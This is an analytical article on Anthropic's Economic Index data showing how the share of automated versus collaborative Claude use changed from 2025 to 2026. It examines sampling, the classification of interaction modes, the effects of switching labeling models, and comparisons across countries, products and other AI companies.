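# Anthropic's September 2025 finding that automation overtook augmentation on Claude.ai

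## What did Anthropic measure, and how?

In September 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that users of its chat service, Claude.ai, handed over a whole task in 39% of conversations, up from 27% about eight months earlier. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) noted that automated use of the model Claude exceeded collaborative use for the first time in the company's records.

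The figures come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports and datasets that the company began in February 2025 to track what people do with Claude. In a later report, Anthropic (2026) describes the aim as understanding AI's economic effects early, so that researchers and policymakers have time to prepare. At the launch, Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) pointed out that only AI providers can directly see what people do with their tools. This access is a strength because the Index does not rely on users' memories, but it also means that outsiders can reanalyze the totals Anthropic publishes without being able to check them against the conversations.

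### Jobs as bundles of tasks

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), the first paper of the Index, uses a framework that the economist David Autor and others have developed since 2003. In this framework, a job is a bundle of tasks, such as debugging code or cutting hair, each of which a worker or a machine might do. New technology seldom takes over all of a job's tasks. In an example from Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, AI leaves some of a nurse's tasks unchanged, augments some, automates others and creates a few new ones.

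Economists separate automation from augmentation because a machine that replaces people in a task reduces the need for them in that task, while one that complements them can make their labor more valuable. Anthropic uses this distinction in its measure of how exposed an occupation is to AI, which rises with the share of automated use.

In the Index, though, "automation" and "augmentation" refer only to how a user and Claude divide the work within one conversation. Anthropic describes automation as delegating to Claude and augmentation as collaborating with it. An "automated" conversation doesn't have to involve a worker who used to do the task.

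### From a million conversations to a percentage

For the September figures, Anthropic drew a random sample of 1 million conversations from August 4 to 11, 2025, on the Free and Pro plans of Claude.ai. It first excluded conversations that its systems had flagged as possible safety violations. Each conversation is counted separately, so a person who opens thirty chats can count thirty times. Handa and colleagues had tested counting accounts instead, and the ranking of occupational categories barely changed. They did not run that test on the split between automation and augmentation.

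Appel and colleagues compare August with two earlier rounds, one from December 2024 and January 2025 and one from February and March 2025. The first automation figure comes from a single week, December 16 to 23, 2024, though later reports date it to January. Handa and colleagues warn that seven days may not represent longer periods. They also seem to have kept flagged conversations in their main analysis, since they mention removing them only as a change made for a robustness check. The August sample therefore probably contains fewer of them than its baseline. It is hard to say which way this biases the comparison. In Utah, where Appel and colleagues suspected coordinated abuse, the directive share was well above average, so removing similar traffic from the August sample would have lowered its directive share.

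Claude reads the sampled conversations inside a system called Clio and answers a fixed set of questions about each one, such as which task the assistant performs. Anthropic's analysts do not read the conversations and see only totals.

Claude identifies the task in each conversation by matching it to a statement in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. O*NET has 19,530 task statements, too many for Claude to consider at once, so Handa and colleagues arranged them in a tree, with 474 headings above the statements and 12 broader headings at the top. They converted each statement into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, put similar statements into groups of about 40, and had Claude propose, merge and name the headings.

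A small Claude model first checks whether a conversation possibly involves an occupational task. If it does, Claude picks the best heading at the top of the task tree, then the best one beneath it, until it reaches a single task statement. A request to polish a press release might end at "Edit or rewrite existing copy as necessary." If several occupations share a statement, Anthropic splits the count equally among them. It excludes tasks with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than 5 accounts, which protects individuals and removes some noise but also removes the rarest uses.

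These matches are less reliable at finer levels of detail. Handa and colleagues repeated the matching on clusters of conversations instead of single ones. The correlation between the two methods' results was at least 0.95 for broad occupational categories, but fell as low as 0.70 for occupations and 0.47 for individual tasks.

The overall split does not depend on the task match, because Claude labels the style of interaction separately. Baselight's *Anthropic Economic Index*, a third-party copy of the documentation for the September data, defines each style's share as a percentage of all conversations in a given place. The task match matters when Anthropic combines the two labels to show how automated each kind of work is.

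### Five modes in two groups

Claude sorts each conversation into one of five modes, and Anthropic gathers the modes into two groups. Suppose a shop owner has to send a supplier a letter in French:

| Mode | What the user does | With the French letter | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over the task with little back-and-forth | Pastes in the English text, asks for a translation and leaves with it | Automation |
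| Feedback loop | Reports results from outside the chat while Claude does the task | Reports that the supplier's web form rejected the text as too long, then reports the next error | Automation |
| Task iteration | Refines Claude's output over several turns | Asks for a warmer opening, then a firmer line about the delivery date | Augmentation |
| Learning | Seeks understanding, not a finished product | Asks how formal a French business letter should be, and why | Augmentation |
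| Validation | Asks Claude to check the user's own work | Translates the letter alone and asks Claude to find the mistakes | Augmentation |

In the first sample, most directive conversations were about writing and other content. Feedback loops were nearly all coding, with users pasting in one error message after another. Validation was the smallest mode and was almost all translation.

A directive conversation may leave little to Claude's judgment. In its January report, Anthropic (2026) gives the example of "Translate this paragraph into French", where the user delegates the whole task but Claude has few decisions to make. A higher directive share can therefore come from many small tasks as easily as from large projects.

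### How well did Anthropic check the label?

Handa and colleagues print the classification prompt in an appendix. They instructed Claude to reason for two or three sentences and then choose the mode that appears most often in the conversation. They also encouraged it to answer "None" "liberally". Yet in the figures Anthropic later gave for this first sample, only about 3% of conversations fall outside the five modes. Claude may have put some of the other 97% in modes that didn't fit them.

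The same paper reports a human check of the mode labels. The researchers could not open ordinary conversations, so they used 150 on which users had submitted feedback, and they acknowledge that these probably differ from normal use. Human raters judged that Claude had chosen the best mode in 136 of the 150 (90.7%). In a parallel check of 150 task labels, they found 95.3% acceptable at the top of the tree, 91.3% in the middle and 86% at the level of O*NET statements. The mode labels therefore scored higher than the most specific task labels, even though they were held to a stricter standard ("best" rather than "acceptable").

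This is decent but thin evidence. With 150 cases, sampling error alone puts the true rate anywhere from about 85% to 94%. Handa and colleagues give one pooled figure, with no accuracy for each mode and no measure of how often raters agreed with one another. The missing accuracy by mode matters most, because only some errors affect the headline result. If Claude confuses directive conversations with task iteration, it mixes up automation and augmentation, whereas confusing them with feedback loops does no harm because both count as automation. The raters also assessed labels that Claude had already assigned, which is an easier test to pass than comparing Claude's labels with ones people chose without seeing them.

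A constant error would have little effect on a trend, but the error may have varied because Anthropic has changed the classifying model between reports. The human checks that Anthropic described in January 2026 covered nine new classifiers, for things like task success, but not the five modes.

### Hard cases

If a manager asks Claude for a memo and then spends an hour rewriting it, the Index counts the conversation as directive, and so as automation, because the rewriting happens outside the transcript. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot see whether users paste in code unchanged, check facts elsewhere or treat an answer only as inspiration. They suggest that the true share of augmentation may be higher than they measured. The Index can also overstate augmentation. If someone has Claude explain a clause in a lease and therefore never calls a lawyer, the conversation is classed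 as learning, which counts as augmentation.

Many conversations have no link to paid work. To pass the screen, a conversation only has to *possibly* involve an occupational task, so a diet plan for oneself can count as dietitians' work and a vacation itinerary as travel agents' work. Handa and colleagues found that 23% of the conversations that passed their screen were not for work. Using a later classifier, Anthropic estimated that Claude.ai use in November 2025 was 46% work, 19% coursework and 35% personal. Typical directive tasks in the first sample included geometry problems, many of which presumably came from students.

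Feedback loops are the hardest mode to classify. A programmer might paste in a dozen error messages, each with a guess about where the fault is. Under the 2025 prompt, the conversation is a feedback loop if the human is "mainly providing feedback from the environment", and task iteration if the human is refining Claude's output. Claude chooses the more frequent pattern, regardless of the programmer's skill or effort, and that choice determines whether the conversation counts as automation or augmentation.

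Anthropic's own examples blur the boundary between feedback loops and task iteration. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) illustrates a feedback loop with a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to "make it more casual". Under the 2025 prompt's wording, this looks like task iteration, since the user supplies a preference and no information from outside the chat. If Claude classified such exchanges as feedback loops, measured automation would rise without any change in what people do.

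### Two denominators and a regrouping

The first split appears in two versions, even under Anthropic's own grouping. Handa and colleagues gave 57% augmentation and 43% automation, while the January 2026 report gives 56% and 41%. According to a footnote in the later report, some conversations match none of the five modes, which is consistent with the 3% left over. The original paper probably excluded these conversations before calculating the shares. Unrounded values of 55.6% and 41.4%, for instance, would round to the later pair, and dividing each by their sum of 97% gives 57.3% and 42.7%, which round to the earlier pair. The documentation that Baselight reproduces uses the same convention, giving automation as a percentage of "classifiable" conversations only. For comparing the first sample with the shares in the January 2026 report, 41% is the right starting figure, because those shares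 include the unmatched conversations in the total.

Reclassifying a whole mode of interaction changes the result far more. *The AI Skills Shift* (Jadhav and Danve, 2026) used Index data to report that 78.7% of interactions were augmentation. It counted only directive conversations (21.3%) as automation and included feedback loops (32.5%) in augmentation. Anthropic classifies feedback loops as automation, which would bring the automation share in the same data to 53.8%.

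Their percentages may not be shares of conversations, either. Jadhav and Danve worked from interaction patterns for 3,364 tasks and do not state how they weighted the tasks. Anthropic's public data repository, *EconomicIndex* (2025), has a by-task file separate from the files of overall shares. A plain average over tasks would give a task with 15 conversations as much weight as software debugging. Their analysis certainly differs from Anthropic's in some way, because Anthropic's figures for the first sample imply that feedback loops made up about 14% of conversations (41% automation less 27% directive), less than half of what Jadhav and Danve report.

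Equal weighting does not obviously explain that gap. Feedback loops cluster in coding, which makes up a much larger share of Claude's traffic than of the O*NET task list, so a plain average should shrink their share. The labels may also have been mixed up. Jadhav and Danve describe feedback loops as exchanges in which people "iteratively refine AI outputs", which is the Index's definition of task iteration. If the 32.5% belongs to task iteration, feedback loops can make up at most the 16.3% left after the three modes Jadhav and Danve quantify, and automation under Anthropic's grouping would be at most 37.6%. Until their weighting and labels are settled, the 78.7% cannot be treated as measuring the same thing as Anthropic's percentages.

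## Did automation really overtake augmentation, and did it last?

In the August 2025 data, automation led augmentation on Claude.ai by 49% to 47%, but by November augmentation was ahead by 52% to 45%. Even the August lead is doubtful, because it seems to depend on which Claude model labeled the conversations. The growth of directive use is better established, although more than half of that growth had reversed by November.

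### Five rounds of data

| Data from | Directive | Feedback loops | Automation (both) | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 27% | 14% | 41% | 56% |
| March 2025 | – | – | 43%* | 57%* |
| August 2025 | 39% | 10% | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 13% | 45% | 52% |
| February 2026 | about 33% | about 11% | about 44% | 53% |

*Probably a share of classifiable conversations only. On that basis January was also 43% and 57%.

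The January, August and November figures are Anthropic's, with the feedback loop shares calculated by subtraction. For March, *Insights from Claude 3.7 Sonnet* (2025) reports that augmentation still made up 57% of use but gives no directive share.

The February 2026 row relies on a tally of Anthropic's public dataset on the blog Stacked Stories, which put augmentation at 52.8%. The marketing news site PPC Land gives 53%. The cells for directive use and feedback loops are approximate because the blog gives only their changes since the first release (up 5.8 points for directive use and down 2.8 for feedback loops), not their levels.

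From January to August, directive use rose by 12 percentage points but automation rose by only 8, because feedback loops fell from 14% to 10%. Suppose a programmer used to paste in three error messages before a script worked, and now gets a working script on the first attempt. The conversation would now count as directive instead of a feedback loop, and the automation total would stay the same. The rest of the increase in directive use was matched by a fall in augmentation, and Appel and colleagues found that task iteration and learning fell the most.

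All of the net shift towards automation came after March. The split between automation and augmentation was the same in the first two rounds, though learning rose from about 23% to about 28% of use.

From January 2025 to February 2026, automation had a small net gain of about 3 points. Task iteration fell from roughly 31% to 25.6%, while validation grew from 2.7% to 4.9%. Stacked Stories calls learning stable because it began and ended at about 22.5%, but it had risen to 28% in March 2025.

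The same author describes automation as "nearly overtaking" augmentation in the August data. That is wrong on Anthropic's figures, which put automation at 49.1% and augmentation at 47%. Automation fell just short of half of all conversations because 3.9% fitted none of the five modes. Among the conversations Claude could classify, automation made up about 51%.

### The crossover depends on the labeling model

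Random sampling error can't explain a 2-point lead in a sample of a million conversations, because for a share near one half it is only about a tenth of a point. Errors in the labels are a much bigger worry, since human raters had rejected about one in eleven labels.

Anthropic also used a different model to label each round of data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labeled the first round, Claude 3.7 Sonnet the March data, Claude Sonnet 4 the August data and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the November data. If someone asks for a cover letter and then requests one small change, one model might reasonably class the conversation as directive and another as task iteration.

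Appel and colleagues tested for this by running the August data through the older Sonnet 3.7. They report in a footnote that automation came out at 45% instead of 49%, but they don't give the matching figure for augmentation. If the unclassified share stayed at 3.9%, as it was with Sonnet 4, augmentation was about 51% and led by 6 points. For automation to have led at 45%, more than 10% of conversations would have had to go unclassified, well over twice Sonnet 4's share. So the crossover probably never happened on the older model's labels, although this is an inference from Anthropic's numbers that Anthropic itself has not drawn.

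Sonnet 4's labels may be more accurate than Sonnet 3.7's, since Anthropic found that 3.7 Sonnet classified more accurately than 3.5 Sonnet on its internal benchmarks when it made that earlier switch. But measuring a trend requires using the same labeler at both dates, and Sonnet 3.7 is the only model with published results for two rounds. The March figure of 43% becomes roughly 42% if about 3% of conversations went unclassified. On Sonnet 3.7's labels, then, automation rose by about 3 points between March and August.

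If Sonnet 4 had labeled both rounds, and had added the same 4 points to automation's share in March as it did in August, augmentation would have led in March by about 51% to 46%. Automation would still have moved slightly ahead by August, but after a rise of about 3 points instead of the reported 8. Whichever model labels more accurately, roughly half of the reported growth in automation looks like a result of the change of labeler.

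The rise in directive use holds up better under this check. Appel and colleagues report that it was still significant under Sonnet 3.7, though they do not say how many percentage points remained. They also examined whether the directive share had risen only because people were bringing Claude more work that is usually directive, such as translation. They found instead that directive use had grown across a wide range of occupational categories.

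### Augmentation leads again

In the sample from November 13 to 20, 2025, directive use was down 7 points and augmentation was up 5. Anthropic says the shift was broad across occupational groups and came mainly from people iterating on tasks with Claude and, to a lesser extent, from people asking for explanations.

In January 2026, Anthropic concluded that the August spike had overstated the speed of change, but that the underlying trend was still towards automation because automation's share in November was higher than a year earlier. The evidence supports the first conclusion well. The second is based on a rise from 41% to 45%, which is no larger than the difference between two models labeling the same conversations. Directive use is better evidence for the trend, since a gain of 5 or 6 points remained in both November and February.

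There is as much reason to doubt the reversal as the crossover. Automation fell by 4 points between August and November, but the labeling model also changed, from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic notes the change and says such effects "tend to be modest", but the only one it has published is also 4 points. Automation was 45% in August when Sonnet 3.7 labeled the data, and 45% in November when Sonnet 4.5 did. If those two models label alike, automation did not fall that autumn but rose gradually and then leveled off. Labeling the August data with Sonnet 4.5 would show whether automation fell.

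The samples also differed. The August sample covered the Free and Pro plans, while the November sample also included Max, a more expensive plan for heavy users. Anthropic does not isolate the effect of this difference on the split.

Anthropic suggests that the reversal, if it was real, may have happened because product changes between the two samples encouraged more collaborative use. In that period, Claude.ai gained file creation, persistent memory, and Skills, which let users customize Claude for a particular workflow.

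This is conjecture. Anthropic did not compare people who used the new features with people who didn't, and it is not obvious whether the features should increase or decrease automation. People who can get a finished spreadsheet from one request have less reason to iterate, and they have fewer corrections to make if Claude remembers their preferences. Anthropic had also linked the earlier rise in delegation partly to improved "platform functionality". If new features can explain both a rise and a fall, someone needs to measure their effects before they can explain much about either.

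The school calendar might also explain this change, though Anthropic does not propose it. Many students are on vacation in early August and studying in mid-November, and educational tasks grew from about 13% to 15% of use between the two samples. But students seeking explanations would have raised the learning share, whereas task iteration accounted for most of the change. In the February data, Anthropic found that coursework had dropped from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because of winter breaks, yet automation did not come back.

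Each round covers only about a week. When Anthropic later began to sample continuously, it found that requests about taxes were eight times as common on April 14, 2026 as on an average day in May. Most other uses of Claude will vary less, but it is hard to tell a trend from a fluctuation with only three or four single weeks of data.

### Why did people delegate more?

Anthropic offered three explanations for the growth in directive use. Claude may have become good enough to get things right the first time, users may have learned to trust it with whole tasks, or different people may have started using it.

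The best evidence for better models comes from coding. Appel and colleagues found that creating new code grew from 4.1% to 8.6% of use, while debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. We would expect both changes if Claude's code worked more often. We would also expect feedback loops, which were nearly all coding in the first sample, to shrink, as they did.

The coding categories are imprecise, however. Most of the growth in "new code" comes from a single O*NET task, "write new programs or modify existing programs", which rose from 1.5% to 4.9% and also covers work on old code. Some debugging tasks grew too, and diagnosing hardware and software problems rose from 1.6% to 2.5%. Programmers were also moving work from Claude.ai to other Anthropic products, which could change the mix of coding tasks that remained on Claude.ai.

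The timing does not fit any simple version of this explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Anthropic's most capable model when it came out, and the vast majority of conversations in the March sample, which covers the 11 days after its launch, used it. Yet the balance between automation and augmentation did not change. The February 2026 sample came three months after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and coincided with the release of Opus 4.6, and augmentation rose slightly. Habits may lag behind capabilities, so an 11-day window could miss an effect that takes months. But if better models steadily produced more delegation, its share should not have fallen between August 2025 and February 2026.

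New features contributed a little. Anthropic added web search in March 2025 and a Research mode in April, and the two matching tasks, searching electronic sources and internet-based research, grew from almost nothing to 0.49% and 0.27% of use. People tend to delegate such work; in Anthropic's data for May 2026, 57% of conversations about searching electronic sources were directive. But the two tasks together made up less than 1% of use in August 2025, so they would account for less than 1 of the 12 points even if all of those conversations had been directive.

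### Do experienced users delegate more?

In its March 2026 report, Anthropic compared people who had signed up at least six months before the February sample with everyone else. The longer-standing users were more likely to iterate with Claude and much less likely to hand over a task in a directive way. If people learn to delegate by using Claude, longer-standing users should delegate more. Anthropic acknowledged that the result "pushes back" against its earlier hypothesis that automated use would be more typical of experienced users.

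The experienced group did seem to be good at using Claude. Their conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, by Claude's own assessment. The gap shrank to about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, and was about 4 after further controls for factors such as model, type of use and country. So the people who got the most out of Claude iterated more, and they do not seem to have succeeded by choosing easier work.

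This difference may not mean that people change their habits with experience. People who signed up a year earlier and then stopped using Claude are missing from the data. If those who only wanted quick answers were more likely to leave, the remaining veterans would look collaborative even if no one had changed their habits. Early adopters also differ from later ones. More of them may be programmers, for example, and the longer-standing group used Claude for work 7 percentage points more often. Anthropic used controls when comparing the two groups' success, but it compared how much they iterate and delegate using plain averages, so differences in the work they bring could explain some of that gap.

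The comparison is also between different people at one time, so it doesn't show whether each person learns to delegate more. A user could delegate more each month and still delegate less than newcomers do. To test the idea properly, Anthropic would need to follow individual accounts from their first weeks.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions in Claude Code, the company's tool for delegating programming work, and found that the more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. Knowing a subject is different from having had an account for six months, and a coding agent lends itself to delegation more than a chat window does. Experts may well hand over more when they can specify exactly what they want, while experienced chat users may iterate more because they bring harder problems. The March 2026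 finding counts against the claim that experience made Claude.ai users delegate more, but it does not show that experience makes people delegate less in general.

### A changing user base

The finding about experienced users makes it more plausible that an influx of newcomers contributed to the rise in the directive share. If newcomers delegate more, their arrival would raise the share even if no individual changed their behavior. Appel and colleagues list the broadening of Claude's consumer base over this period as a possible cause. Their check on occupational categories does not rule this out, because new users could bring the same kinds of tasks as existing users and handle them differently.

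A changing user base could easily explain part of the 12-point rise, but it would be hard for it to explain all of it. Suppose newcomers delegated in 40% of conversations and established users in 30%. If newcomers went from half of all conversations to 80%, the directive share would rise by only 3 points. Even if newcomers replaced every established user, it would rise by at most 10 points. The change in users could explain the full rise only if the two groups differed by more than 12 points and turnover was very high.

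Later data give this explanation limited support. Anthropic reported that growing signups from around February 2026 brought in more casual users, who asked for simple things such as sports scores and haikus. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations, but directive use barely changed, by the estimate in the table, and augmentation rose slightly. However, the sample ended on February 12, so it may include only the start of the influx.

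Geographic data might have helped show whether automation rose because existing users changed their habits or because new users joined, since people in some countries delegate more than people in others. But Anthropic first published a geographic breakdown with the August data, so there is no earlier one to compare it with.

None of the three explanations accounts for both the rise and the fall. Improved models and a broader user base probably each contributed to the growth in directive use, while the case that users learned to delegate is the weakest. If the change of labeler inflated the August figures, the actual rise was smaller than it appeared.

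### Where the comparable series ends

February 2026 is the last point that belongs in the table. For its June 2026 report, Anthropic replaced the short samples with continuous sampling and began publishing monthly data. It also combined ordinary chats with sessions in Cowork, a product in which Claude carries out longer tasks with less supervision. Adding Cowork could have changed the split even if people chatted the same way as before. The main text of the June report uses the automation share only to compare groups of survey respondents, and gives no overall figure to compare with earlier ones. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's dashboard still listed June 26 as its last update.

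Anthropic still publishes the five modes for each task, but extending the series with its May 2026 data raises the old problem of different denominators. For searching electronic sources, the dashboard data give an automation share of 67.2%, but the directive and feedback-loop shares add up to only 64.4%. They differ because only the automation figure excludes unclassified conversations. That gap of almost 3 points is larger than automation's lead in August 2025.

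## How does delegation differ across countries, products and AI companies?

People delegate less to Claude in countries that use it heavily, while businesses that build Claude into their own software appear to delegate far more than people using chat. The country pattern has appeared in two rounds of data, but nobody has explained it. The gap between chat and business use partly reflects what Anthropic counts as one record, and the same problem is worse in comparisons with other AI companies.

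### Countries that use Claude more delegate less

To compare countries of different sizes, Appel and colleagues introduced the Anthropic AI Usage Index, which divides a country's share of Claude.ai use by its share of the working-age population (ages 15 to 64). In August 2025, the US had 21.6% of use and about 6% of the working-age population of the countries compared, for an index of 3.62. Israel had the highest index, at 7, while India's was 0.27 and Nigeria's was 0.2.

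Income predicts most of the variation in Claude use per person across countries. On average, 1% more GDP per working-age person is associated with about 0.7% more use, so a country twice as rich as another would have about 60% more use. Richer countries also have better internet access and more office workers, so income itself may not be the cause.

Countries also bring Claude different work. Coding makes up more than half of use in India, against about a third worldwide. If people automate coding more than other tasks, a country could have a high automation share just because it has many programmers. Appel and colleagues adjusted for this in three steps:

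1. They calculated the automation share to expect from each country's mix of tasks. Suppose people worldwide automate 60% of coding conversations and 40% of tutoring ones. A country that divides its use equally between the two has an expected share of 50%.
2. They fitted one line that predicts a country's actual automation share from its expected share, and another that predicts its Usage Index from the same number.
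3. They measured how far each country lies above or below each line, and checked whether the two distances go together.

They found that countries with more use than their task mix predicts have less automation than it predicts. Each extra point on the usage index was associated with an automation share about 3.1 percentage points lower. For two countries with the same task mix whose use differs as much as India's and the US's, this implies a difference in automation share of about 10 points. That is larger than the 8-point rise in automation that Anthropic reported between January and August 2025. After adjusting for task mix, differences in use account for 39% of the remaining variation in automation (R² = 0.39).

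A single model labeled every country's conversations, so this comparison avoids the main weakness of the trend over time. Anthropic also found in November 2025, after switching to a different labeling model, that high-use countries automate less.

But the adjustment can't remove differences within a task. "Write new programs or modify existing programs" might mean a student's exercise in one country and a company's billing system in another. Anthropic found that coursework makes up the largest share of use in the poorest countries, and students who hand over their homework could raise the automation share there. The results for small countries are also imprecise. Appel and colleagues included any country with at least 200 conversations, and with 200 conversations the margin of error on the automation share is about 7 percentage points either way.

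Anthropic speculates that cultural and economic factors affect how much people delegate, or that early adopters in each country automate more. The idea about early adopters fits poorly with Anthropic's later finding that longer-term users delegate less, though the first people to try Claude in a country may still have fairly new accounts. Another possible explanation is that people in poorer countries are more likely to use the Free plan, where usage limits give them a reason to finish in fewer turns. Anthropic's country figures combine the plans, so they can't show whether this happens.

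Anthropic found no significant relationship between use and automation across US states in November. The company suggests that incomes and uses may vary too little within one country for the pattern to appear.

Abusive traffic can also distort state figures. In August, Utah's share of US use was 3.78 times its share of the working-age population, just behind Washington, DC (3.82) and far ahead of California (2.13). Appel and colleagues suspected that some of Utah's use was coordinated abuse, although their robustness checks gave them no reason to think it drove their results. For the November data, Anthropic dropped Wyoming and the Seychelles from its geographic analyses because so much of their traffic was abusive. A script that sends thousands of requests without following up raises the directive share, and in a small state or country it can outweigh ordinary use.

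None of this shows that a country will delegate less as its use of Claude grows. Countries with lower use have done little catching up that could test the idea, as Anthropic found that use per head had become slightly more concentrated in the leading countries by February 2026. Use did spread more evenly across US states, but the link between use and automation wasn't significant there.

### Why business use looks so automated

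Businesses and developers mostly use Claude through the API, which lets their software send requests directly. Appel and colleagues classed 77% of API transcripts from August 2025 as automation and 12% as augmentation. They found more automation than augmentation in about 97% of tasks on the API, compared with 47% of tasks on Claude.ai.

Some of this difference must be real. A company that wants to sort ten thousand invoices writes a program that sends each one to Claude and files the answer, without anyone discussing the results. People who want to talk a problem through are more likely to open a chat window.

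But the comparison is uneven because an API record is a single prompt and response, while a Claude.ai record is a whole conversation. Anthropic explains that nothing links an API request to earlier exchanges. Suppose a law firm builds a drafting assistant on Claude, and a lawyer spends ten rounds improving a contract with it. On Claude.ai, this would be one conversation of task iteration, but on the API it becomes up to ten separate records, many of which could look like one-off instructions. Anthropic has not published an estimate of how much this raises the API's automation share. It could estimate the effect by splitting a sample of Claude.ai conversations into single exchanges and labeling those.

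The 97% figure has another weakness. Anthropic's privacy threshold also hides rare combinations of task and mode, and Appel and colleagues counted these as zero in this analysis. If a task had 16 directive transcripts, 14 of task iteration and 14 of learning, the two augmentation modes would fall below the threshold of 15. The task would then count as dominated by automation, even though augmentation was more common. This can affect only rare tasks, but the 97% figure weights all tasks equally.

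API customers do not seem to be delegating especially large tasks, either. In November 2025, about three-quarters of API records were automated and 64% were directive, twice the directive share on Claude.ai. Yet by Claude's estimates, the average API task would take a person 1.7 hours, compared with 3.1 hours for a Claude.ai task, and API users gave Claude less freedom to make decisions. Claude also judged it had succeeded in 49% of API records, compared with 67% of Claude.ai chats. Looking at one exchange at a time may again explain some of these gaps, since a fragment of a long job tends to look short and unfinished.

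Appel and colleagues also examined what limits business use. Across tasks, 1% more input went with only 0.38% more output, so tasks with twice as much input had answers about 30% longer. They use answer length as a rough measure of a task's complexity, and conclude that businesses may struggle to delegate complex work when the information Claude needs is scattered across departments or exists only in people's heads. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that the same pattern could appear if models make poorer use of very long inputs.

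Cost seems to matter less. After controlling for the type of task, Anthropic found that a 1% higher cost was associated with 0.29% less use. Cost explained only about 2.5% of the remaining variation in use, and Anthropic calls the analysis preliminary.

### Coding moves to Claude Code

By February 2026, the API's automation share had "decreased sharply", according to the main text of Anthropic's March 2026 report, which gives neither a percentage nor a cause. The most likely cause is Claude Code, which had grown to make up a large share of the sampled API traffic. Claude Code splits a job into many small API calls, and Anthropic labels each call as a separate task.

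A change in the labels could therefore have produced much of the fall. Anthropic reports that augmentation on the API rose only slightly over the same period, so if automation fell sharply, many more records must have fitted none of the five modes. An agent's intermediate steps might explain this. When Claude Code reads a file in the middle of a job, the exchange may contain no human message, so there is no style of collaboration to classify. If this inference from Anthropic's description is right, programmers could have been delegating more than ever while the measured share of automation fell.

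The spread of Claude Code could also lower the automation share on Claude.ai, even if people delegate more overall. Suppose people have 100 conversations on Claude.ai, 48 of them automated. Programmers then move 20 of the automated conversations to Claude Code and, because delegating is easier there, run 30 automated sessions instead of 20. The automation share on Claude.ai falls to 35% (28 of 80 conversations), but the share across both products rises from 48% to about 53% (58 of 110).

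Programmers leaving Claude.ai can probably explain only part of why augmentation regained its lead in November 2025. Computer and mathematical tasks, which are mostly coding, fell from 37% to 34% of Claude.ai conversations between August and November. Even if departing programmers caused that whole decline and all the conversations lost were automated, the automation share would have dropped by only about 2.4 points. The reported drop was 4 points, and it was not confined to coding.

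It is also unclear how much coding has left Claude.ai. Anthropic states that coding's share there fell by 18% between August 2025 and February 2026, which would take it from 37% to about 30%, but the same report gives the February share as 35%. The two figures may use different denominators.

There is better evidence that people delegate more in Claude Code than in chat. Anthropic's June 2026 report compared whole Claude Code sessions with conversations in ordinary chat and Cowork. For blog posts and articles, the requests were similar, but the median conversation in chat and Cowork had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt.

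Anthropic also had Claude rate its autonomy in each session from 1 to 5. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more on the same tasks, and the rest came from differences in what they produced. The gap was still 0.26 points when Anthropic compared only sessions that used its Sonnet models, so more capable models don't fully explain it.

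The product may not explain the whole difference, because people choose which one to use. Someone with detailed notes for a blog post might give them to Claude Code in one prompt, while someone with a vague idea might start in chat. But the comparison uses sessions for both products, so it isn't distorted in the way the API comparison is. It also suggests that counting only Claude.ai chats will miss a growing part of delegation.

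### ChatGPT and Gemini

Other AI companies have published studies of their own users, with different labels. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) analyzes almost 15 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026, taken from the Gemini app, Google's AI Mode for search and unpaid use of the Gemini API.

They found that people were trying to automate a task from end to end in less than 10% of conversations about "non-routine cognitive" work, such as testing hypotheses or creative design. The share was more than a quarter for routine cognitive work, which follows rules that someone could write down. Non-routine cognitive tasks made up about 65% of work interactions and routine ones about 21%, so the share for all work was probably near 10%.

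This is still far below Anthropic's figures:

| Product | What receives one label | What counts as automation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai, November 2025 | A conversation | Directive use or a feedback loop | 45% |
| Claude API, November 2025 | One prompt and response | Directive use or a feedback loop | About 75% |
| Gemini at work, April 2026 | A cluster of similar conversations | Doing a work task, or a major part of it, from end to end | Under 10% (non-routine cognitive); over 25% (routine cognitive) |

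Much of the gap comes from Google's stricter definition of automation. Anthropic looks at how the user and the AI divide the work in a conversation, whereas Google compares the request with the larger job. Suppose an accountant preparing a tax return asks an AI to verify a list of transactions and leaves with the answer. Anthropic's method would probably class the conversation as directive, because the accountant handed over the request with little discussion. Iscenko and colleagues use nearly the same example for "partial drafting and generation", one of their four categories other than automation, because the tax return remains unfinished.

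Google's practice of labeling clusters rather than individual conversations may lower its automation figure further. Its system summarizes each conversation, groups similar summaries into clusters and gives each cluster a single intent label. If 30% of the conversations in every cluster were attempts at automation and 70% were requests for a partial draft, labeling each cluster by its most common intent would put automation at zero. Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that a cluster can contain several intents, and they describe the method as preliminary.

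They also leave out the products where delegation is likely to be highest. They could not analyze the content of paid API requests, which include enterprise use through Google Cloud, and their data do not yet cover agentic coding or Google Workspace. The result therefore reflects chat and search more than business automation, and it doesn't show that Gemini users delegate less than Claude users.

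OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) covers consumer plans and classifies individual messages by what the user wants. "Asking" means seeking information or advice, "doing" means requesting an output such as a draft or some code, and "expressing" means neither. "Doing" is not equivalent to automation, because someone who requests a cover letter and then four revisions sends five "doing" messages in a conversation that Anthropic would class as augmentation.

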